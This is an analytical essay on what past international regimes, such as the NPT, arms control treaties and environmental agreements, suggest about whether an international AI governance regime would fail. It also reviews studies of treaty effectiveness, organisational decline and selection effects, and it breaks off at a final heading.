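# What Failed, Hollowed-Out and Captured International Regimes Suggest About an AI Regime

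## What do skeptics infer about AI from failed international regimes?

An international regime is the set of rules, decision procedures and bodies through which states jointly govern one issue. States have built regimes for nuclear weapons, whaling, shipping, trade and the ozone layer, and since 2023 more and more governments, researchers and company heads have called for one on AI. Some want shared safety principles, while others want inspectors to monitor the largest data centres or a ban on AI that surpasses humans. According to The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, twenty countries and the European Union called in autumn 2026 for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. Neither the United States nor China signed, and at the UN Security Council Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, rejected any centralised international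 control of AI.

Skeptics of an AI regime often cite the failures of earlier international regimes. Governments never managed to agree on some of these. They ignored others, gave them too little power and money, or let the regulated industries write the rules. Supporters of an AI regime cite the same history, often the same treaties, to argue the opposite.

### How states make a treaty and run it

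Most regimes rest on a treaty, a written agreement that binds the states that accept it. Governments negotiate the text, sometimes for years, and then sign it. A state that signs announces that it means to join, and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The rules bind the state only once it ratifies the treaty, giving its final consent after whatever approval its constitution requires. In the United States, this takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Governments sometimes sign a treaty without ratifying it. The United States did this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, and Infobae's *De Estocolmo a Ginebra* (2026) lists its refusal to ratify among the reasons Kyoto stumbled. Many treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they bind any state.

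The states that have ratified a treaty, called its parties, meet regularly, usually in a "conference" or "meeting" of the parties, to pass budgets, review each other's conduct and adopt further rules. A permanent staff, called the secretariat, prepares the meetings and collects the reports that members owe. A few regimes also employ inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for poison gas. Neither has much power to punish. Wasil (2024) explained in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the IAEA can inspect a country, judge the evidence and report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any sanctions have to come from the Council or from individual governments.

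Many of these bodies decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes without a vote unless a member formally objects. A veto gives this power to block only to certain members. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges for breaking the chemical weapons ban, but tougher measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia holds a veto and backed Syria.

In a narrower sense, objection is a procedure in some treaties, including several on fisheries and whaling, that lets a member exempt itself from a decision by objecting in time. The decision still applies to everyone else. A party can also usually leave a treaty. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to civil nuclear technology. A state need only give three months' notice and state its reasons to leave.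 The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, two years after it took effect. Other agreements expire. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

### The argument from past failures

Skeptics argue that past regimes on comparable problems failed and that AI is at least as hard to govern as those problems. They conclude that an AI regime would probably fail too.

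*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an essay published in August 2026 by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet, follows these steps closely. It responds to Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who had written in *Foreign Affairs* that the world needs "an AI equivalent to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty". The essay's main reply is that there were five recognised nuclear powers when the treaty was ratified, four more countries have acquired the bomb since, and South Korea and Japan are now debating whether to follow. Of those four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined, pursued a bomb and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The essay argues that American power did far more than the treaty to slow the spread. In its account, most allies went without the bomb because they believed that the United States would defend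 them, Israel built one when it was unsure of American support, and the treaty did nothing to deter North Korea or Pakistan.

The essay then argues that AI is a harder case. Developers have already released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Chinese hackers have used one against Taiwanese government websites. Because cyberattacks happen every day, the essay argues, no sane leader would give up advanced cyber tools and trust others to punish attackers. Nor can the United States offer the kind of guarantee that kept its allies from acquiring nuclear weapons.

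Some supporters of arms control also accept this second step, that AI is at least as hard to govern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues for arms control on military AI and holds that arms control lowered nuclear risks. Yet it accepts three differences between AI and nuclear weapons from an earlier article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead in AI, and they may give less weight to the national interest than the governments that developed nuclear weapons. AI is digital, whereas nuclear weapons need large physical plants. AI can also change faster than diplomats can finish a negotiation, while nuclear technology evolved over decades.

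Fujimoto and Benz add that nobody has an instrument whose reading every expert would accept as proof of what an AI system might do. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did have a suitable instrument. They had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts solved this with a neutron detector, since the two missiles' warheads gave off different neutron signatures.

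Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear analogy, argues that governments can track nuclear material far better than the components of AI, and that the public has not yet had a shock comparable to the bombings of 1945 that would turn fear into political action. The essay also warns that people who use the nuclear analogy overrate the nuclear regime, whose successes are still disputed. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) points out that the United States led the effort to build the nuclear regime when it was the dominant power, while AI is arriving as the world grows more disordered.

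### No deal, a broken deal or a captured one

"Fail" can mean several things here, and skeptics who agree that an AI regime would fail may expect quite different events.

Some skeptics expect that rivals will never reach a serious agreement. Mint summarised this view as holding that regulation is unlikely to work, and that even a feasible pause would not last, because the United States and China desperately fear falling behind each other. The strategist Colin Gray argued more generally in his earlier book *House of Cards* that adversaries hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on any that matters.

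Talks have stalled over much narrower disputes than general hostility. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about how inspections should work and how the treaty should be worded. That summer they settled for a ban that still allowed underground tests. A column in *The Indian Express* draws its warning from the UN's talks on cyber conflict. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce eleven voluntary norms. The next round, in 2016–17, deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war, and the General Assembly then split the work between a Russian-sponsored group and an American-backed one. The column still favours an AI regime, but concludes that a slow, consensus-based process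 cannot keep up with a technology that changes every few months.

Other skeptics expect that one side would break a deal. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue this most explicitly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts and agencies would hold American companies to an agreement, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies ignored it. They find the same asymmetry in two earlier cases. Germany violated the disarmament clauses of the Versailles Treaty, and the other parties knew but lacked the will to respond. The Soviet Union, they write, had an extremely poor record of keeping its arms control treaties, while American institutions prevented the United States from cheating. They add that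 China trails in advanced chips and leading models, so an agreement that slowed everyone would help it even without cheating.

A broader version of this complaint applies to countries in general, not just dictatorships. Meer's *I asked ChatGPT whether humanity should regulate AI* observes that countries have been much better at making pacts than at keeping them. Its example is the more than 3,000 environmental agreements on record, which have not brought the major ecological crises under control.

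A third group expects the regime to be created and then to serve those it was meant to restrain. This is called capture, and the suspects are usually companies. Critics have long made the charge against the UN's shipping agency and the committees that write technical standards. In September 2026, US Vice President JD Vance made a similar charge about AI when he called the AI companies' pleas for regulation a Trojan horse, according to an Associated Press report cited in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Vance was talking about domestic regulation, but the same suspicion would apply to an international body that relied on the companies for its expertise.

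States can capture a regime too. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, in which Dodge and Hochberg believe Beijing would set the rules. They cite the precedent of Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civil nuclear technology under international supervision. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes, and they fear that an AI body would likewise spread what it was supposed to contain. (They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this precedent and the reference to Gray, and that they edited it.) They recommend that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, without any treaty.

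A single treaty could hardly meet all three fates, since nobody can cheat on an agreement that was never reached. A skeptic can still hold all three views by treating the fates as successive obstacles, as Dodge and Hochberg more or less do.

### Advocates and the same history

Mallaby's case for an AI treaty starts from the same nuclear record that the *Free Beacon* finds discouraging. In a June 2026 conversation published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, he distinguished two dangers. The first is war between superpowers, which mutual deterrence prevented during the Cold War. The second is that criminals, terrorists and rogue states will get the technology, which deterrence did not help prevent. The IAEA and the NPT were the response to the second danger, and he wants something similar for AI, even if it means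 looser limits on chip sales to China.

He has often heard the objection that the Chinese cheat and that nobody can make a deal with them. He replies that Khrushchev, who put missiles in Cuba, was not easy to talk to either, and that the United States built the non-proliferation regime around the same time.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and wants a ban on superintelligent AI, answered the skeptics along similar lines in Persuasion in June 2026. He wrote that people had doubted non-proliferation was possible, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. He also disputed the claim that AI leaves nothing to inspect. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced chips, one Dutch company builds the machines that print them, and satellites can see the data centres. He conceded that inspection may be feasible for only a few more years, because better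 algorithms and smaller hardware could make AI development too small to detect.

Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. He says states with opposed world views have worked together on ozone, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation, and he cites two recent agreements, on cybercrime and ocean conservation, as proof that they still do. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), the international lawyers Koh and Walton likewise hold that the warnings from company heads demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, treats China's proposed organisation as a starting point, whereas Dodge and Hochberg see it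 as a trap. The blog argues that governments created the IAEA when nuclear technology exposed the limits of national regulation, and that AI now needs its own institution.

Some views fall in between. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, followed by two decades in which states mostly dismantled what they had, but it does not conclude that verification is impossible. Wasil, after reviewing the Iranian and Syrian cases, thinks it unrealistic to expect steady compliance from anyone. He still favours an AI agreement because its purpose would be to buy time for research on controlling advanced systems, and a treaty that holds for a few decades could do that.

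### When a past failure counts as evidence

A failed regime is evidence about AI only if the cause of its failure also applies to AI. Regimes fail for different reasons: the nature of the problem, weak enforcement, lost legitimacy, capture or a badly designed rule.

In the test-ban talks of 1963, for example, the two sides haggled over inspections because the seismographs of the day could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Their failure to agree on a complete ban therefore bears on AI to the extent that inspectors would have the same trouble telling a forbidden AI project from a permitted one. Miotti thinks the industry is too large to hide. Dodge and Hochberg think the trouble would be worse with AI, since the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. Their disagreement is about chips and data centres, so further study of the 1963 talks would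 not resolve it.

Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, so better detection would have changed little. That case counts against an AI agreement if governments would again fail to act after catching a rival breaking it. The Syrian case is narrower because it depends on the Security Council veto. An AI treaty that left all punishment to the Council would have the same weakness. Members could avoid the veto by agreeing to punish violators themselves, for instance by cutting off their supply of chips, though they would still need the will to act.

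Advocates have to meet the same condition. Infobae attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, to solid science, visible damage and a replacement technology that was ready to use. Anyone who offers it as a model for AI needs to show that AI has counterparts to those advantages, or that the agreement could have worked without them. Sources disagree about what limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Mallaby credits the NPT and its inspectors, while the *Free Beacon* credits American protection. If the *Free Beacon* is right, copying the treaty for AI would leave out the protection that limited the spread.

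## How can one tell why a regime failed?

To learn from a failed regime, one has to know what happened to it and why. States may never have agreed on it, or they may have ignored it. They may also have hollowed it out by taking away its powers, members or money, or let the interests it regulated capture it. Capture can also cause a regime to fail, since an industry that shapes the rules may make them too weak to have much effect.

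One cannot tell why a regime failed from the outcome alone. Talks may collapse because governments want incompatible things, or because a consensus rule let one government block a text that the rest would have signed.

### Five causes and their tests

Most explanations of failure point to one of five causes. Each implies something observable, and each has evidence that would count against it.

| Cause | What one would see if it were the main cause | What would count against it |
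|---|---|---|
| Problem structure: the problem itself rewards cheating or hides it | Regimes on similar problems also do badly, whatever their rules | A regime with different rules did well on much the same problem |
| Enforcement: members know of violations, or could, but nobody makes them costly | Violators pay no price, and violations fall once someone starts to punish them | Members keep the rules and the problem persists, or violators carry on despite heavy penalties |
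| Legitimacy: members or publics no longer accept the body's purpose or its right to decide | Members defy the body or stop funding it even over decisions that cost them little | Only members with something to lose object, and they stop once they get compensation |
| Capture: the regulated interest shapes the rules against the regime's purpose | The rules follow the industry's proposals where these conflict with that purpose | Governments with no stake in the industry wanted the same rules, or the industry lost the main disputes |
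| Design: one specific rule produces the bad result | Results change when members change the rule | Members had a way around the rule and did not use it |

By these tests, Germany's breach of the Versailles Treaty looks like an enforcement failure, at least as Dodge and Hochberg describe it. The Syrian case looks more like a design failure, because Russia had a veto in the Security Council. But to blame the veto, one would have to show that Council sanctions would have achieved more than the sanctions governments could impose without it.

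A bad rule can also be necessary for a regime to exist. If a great power would not have joined without a veto, leaving the veto out would have produced a body without that power, or no body. The veto still explains why the body could not act, but the conflict of interests that made the veto necessary is also part of the cause.

Capture and lost legitimacy are harder to establish. A government may defend an industry without being lobbied, because the industry employs many voters, so a vote in the industry's favour does not prove capture. Drafts, delegation lists and funding records are better evidence, especially if they show a government dropping a position after the industry intervened. Governments have a reason to call an expensive obligation illegitimate, so their complaints are more convincing when they have little money at stake.

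### Whether the regime made a difference

A worsening problem does not prove that a regime failed, because the problem might have become worse still without it. Nor does an improvement prove success. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Helm and Sprinz (2000) proposed a score that compares what happened with two imaginary alternatives, one with no regime and one with a perfect regime. For pollution, it works out as:

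effectiveness = (no-regime level − actual level) / (no-regime level − best collective level)

Suppose countries would emit 100 units of a pollutant without a regime and 40 under a perfect one, and they actually emit 85. The regime has removed 15 of a possible 60 units, so it scores 15/60, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the regime made no difference, and 1 means it achieved as much as a perfect regime would.

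The best collective level is not the treaty's own target, since a treaty with easy targets would then score well. Helm and Sprinz cite the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions, which set the same 30% cut for every participant regardless of cost. The best level is also not zero pollution, because removing the last units may cost more than it is worth.

The score depends on what emissions would have been without the regime, which nobody can observe. If they would have been 90 in the example, the score falls to 5/50, or 0.10. If they would have been 110, it rises to 25/70, or about 0.36. The level before the treaty is a poor substitute, because emissions can fall for other reasons. In Europe, cleaner technology and the collapse of Eastern European economies would have cut pollution even if governments had signed nothing.

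Helm and Sprinz therefore asked experienced policy experts what would have happened and averaged their answers. They applied the score to two European air pollution treaties and found that both had helped but fell well short of the best collective result. Averaging reduces the effect of one expert's bias but would not remove a bias the experts share, such as a tendency to overrate treaties they have spent years working on.

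The score is also more sensitive to measurement error when even a perfect regime could change little. If countries would emit 50 units without a regime and 40 with a perfect one, a one-unit error in measuring actual emissions changes the score by 0.1. In the first example, the same error changes it by less than 0.02. Helm and Sprinz think their approach could extend to trade and security, but it requires a measurable quantity, and it is hard to say what that would be for a weapons ban.

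### Fourteen regimes compared

Miles and colleagues (2002), in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, compared 14 regimes to find out why some succeed. Most dealt with environmental issues such as ozone, whaling, oil pollution from ships and dumping in the North Sea, but some were about other subjects, including satellite telecommunications and nuclear non-proliferation. The team split regimes into components, or into phases before and after a major change. This produced 44 cases, of which 37 were usable.

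In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) describe how researchers wrote a case study of each regime and then rated it on a set of variables. They placed each problem on a scale from 1, for one that the parties saw as predominantly "benign" (their interests largely coincide), to 4, for a strongly "malign" one (their interests conflict). They rated separately how well people understood the problem.

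The other main variable was problem-solving capacity, which combined the regime's institutions (including its voting rules), the distribution of power, and the skill and energy of the people leading the effort. The distribution of power added to capacity when it favoured the "pushers", the governments that wanted stronger action, over the "laggards".

Success depended on both the problem and the regime's capacity to deal with it. A high-capacity regime facing a well-understood problem that was not malign had about a 95% chance of significantly improving behaviour, while a low-capacity regime facing a malign and poorly understood problem had about an 11% chance. Most of the harm came from conflicting interests combined with uncertainty. Conflicting interests alone were not decisive, and solid knowledge reduced their effect.

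This counts against the simplest skeptical argument, that regimes on hard problems are bound to fail, but it does not show that capacity can overcome every problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cases averaged 0.66 for changing behaviour but only 0.46 for solving the problem, judged against the best collective result.

Breitmeier and colleagues checked these findings against a second database of 23 regimes, coded by outside experts. Poor understanding and conflicting interests went with worse results there too. Power in the hands of pushers seemed to help mainly with malign problems. The strongest predictor of success in the second database was a factor missing from the original model: deep and dense rules, which place heavy demands on members and cover the subject in detail.

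The agreement between the two databases is less independent than it looks, since Underdal worked on the first and Young on the second. The samples are small, and experts may rate a regime's problem as harder or easier because they know how the regime turned out. Both databases contain only regimes that states created, so they cannot be used to explain why other negotiations produced no regime. None of the models that Breitmeier and colleagues compare includes a measure of capture.

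They also explain decline poorly. Breitmeier and colleagues used the original model, with one extra variable, to predict how effectiveness changed within a regime from one period to the next. It correctly predicted 72% of the improvements in behaviour in the first database and 80% of the improvements in compliance in the second. But none of the declines it predicted occurred, and it missed all those that did. Decay may have causes other than the reversal of whatever made a regime succeed.

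### How often organisations decline

Decline is common, though estimates depend on what counts as decline. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) sorted international economic organisations since 1950 by how active they were. About 52% were functioning, meaning they met at least once a year and made some progress on their mandate. Nearly 38% were "zombies", which kept their offices open but achieved little of what their founders intended. The remaining 10% were dead, with no meetings and no visible activity.

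The Arab Maghreb Union, founded in 1988, shows how an organisation can drift. It stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency. Algeria tried to revive it with a summit in 2001, but the Moroccan foreign minister stayed away and the meeting collapsed. Its members did not all meet again until 2012.

Gray argues that organisations compete for capable staff, and that those with an attractive location and the freedom to make policy recruit better people and stay active. The outcome therefore depends partly on design, since the founding states choose the location and how much freedom to give. The cause could also run the other way, because able people may avoid an organisation that is already failing.

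*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018) covers intergovernmental organisations in every field. Of the 561 created between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Security organisations died more often than average, usually during geopolitical upheavals, and states tended not to replace them. Technical and scientific bodies died less often, and when one did die, states often created a successor. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found no dominant cause of death.

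In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) found that about 10% of major organisations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. They counted an organisation as major if it had many members, a highly developed institutional structure or a substantial staff. But an organisation can die without having failed. Members closed the International Refugee Organization because they saw less need for it, whereas they gave up on the League of Nations because they thought it had performed badly. When the WTO replaced GATT, an older trade agreement, in 1995, cooperation on trade continued under a new name. Because some deaths are not failures and many of Gray's zombies would count as survivors, neither death rates nor survival rates measure how often organisations fail.

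### Whether withdrawals kill organisations

States announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organisations between 1913 and 2022. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) tests whether these withdrawals caused organisations to die, using data on 532 organisations. About 25% of them died, not counting as deaths the cases where another organisation replaced or absorbed the original.

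On average, a state's withdrawal did not raise the risk that the organization would die. Often the departing state wanted something different from the other members, who could carry on without it, and in 40% of cases it later came back. The exception was the departure of a founding member, which was associated with a risk of death roughly five times higher in the following year, according to the study's estimates.

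Exits by economically powerful states were instead associated with survival. Of the 51 organisations that such a state left, only five eventually died. Some of these states came back, including the United States, which rejoined six of the 12 organisations it left between 1919 and 2011. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in 1996, the agency lost a quarter of its budget, but it cut staff and reorganised, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. The estimated risk of death after such exits is close to zero, probably because organisations rarely died in the year after one, so the estimate is weak evidence that losing a powerful member helps an organisation.

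The result for group departures is fragile. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that the risk rose when a larger share of members left, but the published version found no significant effect. The published version's main data end in 2014, with an extension to 2020, so it cannot show the effects of the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026. It also did not test whether organisations that survive a withdrawal later become zombies.

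Withdrawal can also be a symptom of a regime's failure. The United States and Brazil, both founding members of the International Tin Council, left in 1982, and the council ended in 1990. By then new technology had reduced the demand for tin and producers outside the council were flooding the market, so the council could no longer hold up the price. These market changes probably explain both the withdrawals and the council's end.

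### Causes that act together

The same difficulty affects the five causes, because some of them produce others. *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell, 2006) argues that the structure of a problem influences both the rules that states choose and the results they get. Governments facing a hard problem may accept only weak rules. If the regime then fails, the weak rules look like the cause, even though states might never have agreed to strong ones. Conversely, if states save their toughest rules for their hardest problems, those rules will appear to go with failure.

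In the second database, Breitmeier and colleagues found that regimes with legally binding rules contributed less to solving problems than regimes without them. It seems unlikely that making a rule binding does harm. They suggest that governments may be more reluctant to bind themselves when the rules are demanding, in which case the binding rules would be the less demanding ones.

Sometimes either of two causes is also enough on its own to produce the same failure. A rule that requires near-unanimity can stop a regime from acting, and so can a concentration of power among the laggards. If both are present, abolishing the voting rule may change nothing, since the laggards can still refuse to cooperate. Underdal found in later work that switching from consensus to majority voting seemed to help mainly where the pushers were already more powerful. It therefore makes little sense to ask what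 percentage of such a failure was due to the voting rule.

Comparing similar regimes helps explain why one failed because it holds part of the situation constant. The bans on chemical and biological weapons both cover weapons that a state can make in secret, but only the chemical ban has inspectors. If the chemical ban works better, inspection is a plausible reason, provided that the two kinds of weapon are about equally hard to detect.

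Looking at one regime before and after a rule change avoids that problem, but members often change a rule because they have become more willing to act, and they might have behaved better under the old rule too. The evidence is stronger when a change applies to only part of what a regime covers. Suppose a fisheries body abolishes its objection procedure for tuna but keeps it for swordfish, and the same countries catch both. If overfishing then falls for tuna alone, a general increase in the members' willingness to act cannot easily explain it.

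## Do treaties change what states do?

Case studies of famous failures leave out the many treaties remembered as neither successes nor disasters, but a statistical review can include them. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic review of this kind, and its title is its main finding.

Steven Hoffman recounts on Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases over ten years and went through 24,096 records. It kept 224 studies that quantified the effect of a multilateral treaty, then pooled 199 estimates from 82 of them, covering 53 treaties. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that these 82 had reported their results in enough detail to be pooled. The team judged only two of the 82 to be at serious risk of bias.

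Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the pooled estimates showed no measurable effect. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, that the trade agreement GATT was associated with less child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, worse human rights practices and no gain in health. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

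The team also compared four features that drafters can build into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside those two fields are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement.

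### What lies behind the averages

The team's published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, already planned to compare treaties by field and by enforcement, so these are not patterns that someone noticed afterwards and picked out. But the enforcement result rests on very few treaties. According to Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, enforcement mechanisms appeared in two of the five environmental treaties, nine of the 20 on trade and finance, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. (Yun's news report gives the number of studies as 306 instead of 224, but its treaty counts do add up to 53.)

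If these counts are right, the evidence that enforcement helps treaties outside trade and finance comes from two environmental treaties. The sample contained no security treaties with built-in penalties, so it cannot show whether penalties would make one work. Enforcement also doesn't fully explain the success of the trade and finance treaties, since 11 of the 20 had none. Governments may also accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply, in which case the compliance attributed to penalties would be due to what governments already intended to do.

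The treaties that researchers study are not typical either. On average there were fewer than four estimates per treaty, and some of these came from the same study and data. Trade treaties are convenient to study because governments publish trade figures every year for almost every country. But economists still disagree about how much WTO membership increases trade, because the answer changes with the method and the countries compared. A security treaty is often supposed to prevent something rare, like a war or a new nuclear power, so statisticians have much less data. The review also excluded treaties between only two countries, which rules out New START and would rule out an AI agreement between the United States and China.

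Pooling raises another problem, because the team converted results on child labour, investment and pollution to Z-statistics to combine them. A Z-statistic is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, the margin of uncertainty around it. Suppose two studies both find that a treaty cut a pollutant by 5%. The first has a standard error of 2.5 points, so its Z is 2. The second has four times as much data, so its standard error is 1.25 points and its Z is 4, although the treaty did equally well in both. Z-statistics measure how clearly an effect differs from zero, so fields with plentiful data will tend to score higher even if their treaties do no more good.

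Individual treaties may also have had effects even if the average is near zero. Some may have helped while others did harm, or the studies may have been too imprecise to detect a real effect. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge this when they write that numerous treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", although the original article's title mentions only the first possibility. Studies that compare members with non-members can also miss a treaty's effect if it changes both. For example, a treaty might make a weapon disreputable even in countries that never signed.

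Two of the review's other findings have more than one possible explanation. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to achieve less, which Poirier and Hoffman attribute to drafters weakening the text to satisfy more governments. But large UN forums also handle many of the subjects on which governments disagree most, so the difficulty of those subjects may be the cause. The review also found larger effects in studies that measured from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. Alternatively, governments may sign when they are keenest to act and lose enthusiasm later.

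### States choose which treaties to join

The last explanation is an example of a selection effect, the distortion that arises when the states that join a treaty are those already inclined to do what it asks. The gap between members and non-members has two parts:

members' compliance − non-members' compliance = the treaty's effect on members + the gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose the countries that want to stop using a pesticide all join a treaty banning it, and the rest stay out. If 90% of the members would have stopped without the treaty, compared with 30% of the others, the share that stops will be 60 percentage points higher among members even if the treaty changes nothing. This is more likely when a treaty demands little, since many countries can join without changing what they do.

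Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. If Poirier and Hoffman are right that repressive governments join human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, members' records would look bad even if the treaties improved them slightly. Pooling 82 studies does not solve this, because any bias the studies share remains in the average.

### The dispute over an IMF commitment

Political scientists argued over how to measure this distortion in a well-known exchange about the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. A country that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promises not to restrict payments on its current account. Roughly, it must let people and companies buy foreign currency to pay for imports and other routine foreign transactions.

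In 2000, Beth Simmons found that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of this was a selection effect, and estimated the treaty's own effect at 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) defended the original result in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, published alongside von Stein's article. They had a stake in the outcome, but they reran von Stein's model and changed its assumptions one at a time.

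By their account, von Stein used a version of the Heckman selection model. It estimates two equations together, one for whether a country signs and one for whether it restricts payments, and allows their unmeasured influences to correlate. A strong correlation would suggest that something unmeasured, such as a government's determination to open its economy, affects both signing and compliance. The model then removes this influence from the treaty's estimated effect.

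Simmons and Hopkins object that the model depends on strong assumptions about how these unmeasured influences are distributed. It also works best with a variable that affects restrictions only through whether a country signs, and they say von Stein did not justify any of the ones she used. They also object to a variable that marks the years after a country has signed. Only signatories have such years, so the variable predicts signing perfectly, and the standard method then has no valid solution. The model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999.

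They then asked how much of the drop from 27 to 13 points came from selection at all, since von Stein had changed several other things at the same time. For a country one year past its last restriction, their estimates were:

| Model | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons's approach | 26 | 20 to 32 |
| The same, with a probit model in place of a logit | 22 | 17 to 27 |
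| Simmons's approach, with von Stein's way of handling time | 12.4 | 8 to 17 |
| Von Stein's selection model | 12.9 | −4 to 29 |

Logit and probit are two standard formulas for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The larger change came from how the models handled time. Countries that have recently imposed restrictions are likely to do so again, so a model has to allow for this. Simmons had used a smooth curve for the number of years since the last restriction, while von Stein used two simple markers for the most recent years. With those markers, Simmons's model gives almost the same answer as von Stein's without any correction for selection. When Simmons and Hopkins instead kept von Stein's model and switched off only the correlation between unmeasured influences, the estimate rose from 12.9 to 16.4 points. The kind of selection von Stein was looking for thus explains only a small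 part of the disagreement.

This does not show that 27 is right. The estimate is fragile, because it halves when one way of handling time replaces the other, and Simmons and Hopkins accept that both are reasonable. They tried to make it less fragile by matching each signatory with a non-signatory that was as similar as possible beforehand. They divided the data, which run to 1997, into six-year windows. In 66 windows a country accepted Article VIII in the fifth year, and another 1,634 windows could serve as comparisons.

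Most of the comparison cases were too unlike the signatories to be useful. Judging by their characteristics, the signatories had a 43% chance of signing on average, and the comparison cases 2%. Simmons and Hopkins found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. Each match had to have the same record of restrictions over the previous four years, and they checked that the two groups were alike in income, growth and other respects. They also included three signs that a government wanted an open economy anyway: free movement of capital, GATT or WTO membership, and democracy.

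In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than matched non-signatories, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 43.1. The estimate for the signing year was 17.7 points, and its interval just included zero. These figures suggest the treaty had a real effect, but the interval for the later year is wide enough to include both von Stein's 13 points and Simmons's 27. Matching also cannot correct for unmeasured differences between states. It dropped about a third of the signatories, including many that were very likely to sign, so the result is weak evidence about those states.

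The two sides also read the smaller estimates differently. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII "appears to have little constraining power". Simmons and Hopkins point out that even on the smallest estimates, a country one year past its last restriction had a 24% chance of reimposing restrictions if it had not signed and 11% if it had. On those figures, signing would cut the risk by more than half.

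They also argue that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. Governments that intend to comply are more likely to join, but they may be tempted to back out later, and a formal promise gives them more to lose if they do. A government might also change its behaviour before signing so that it can keep the promise, and a comparison that starts on the day of signing would miss this part of the treaty's effect. The logic seems right to me, but it makes the effect harder to measure, because a government that was going to change anyway would look the same.

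### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop anyone?

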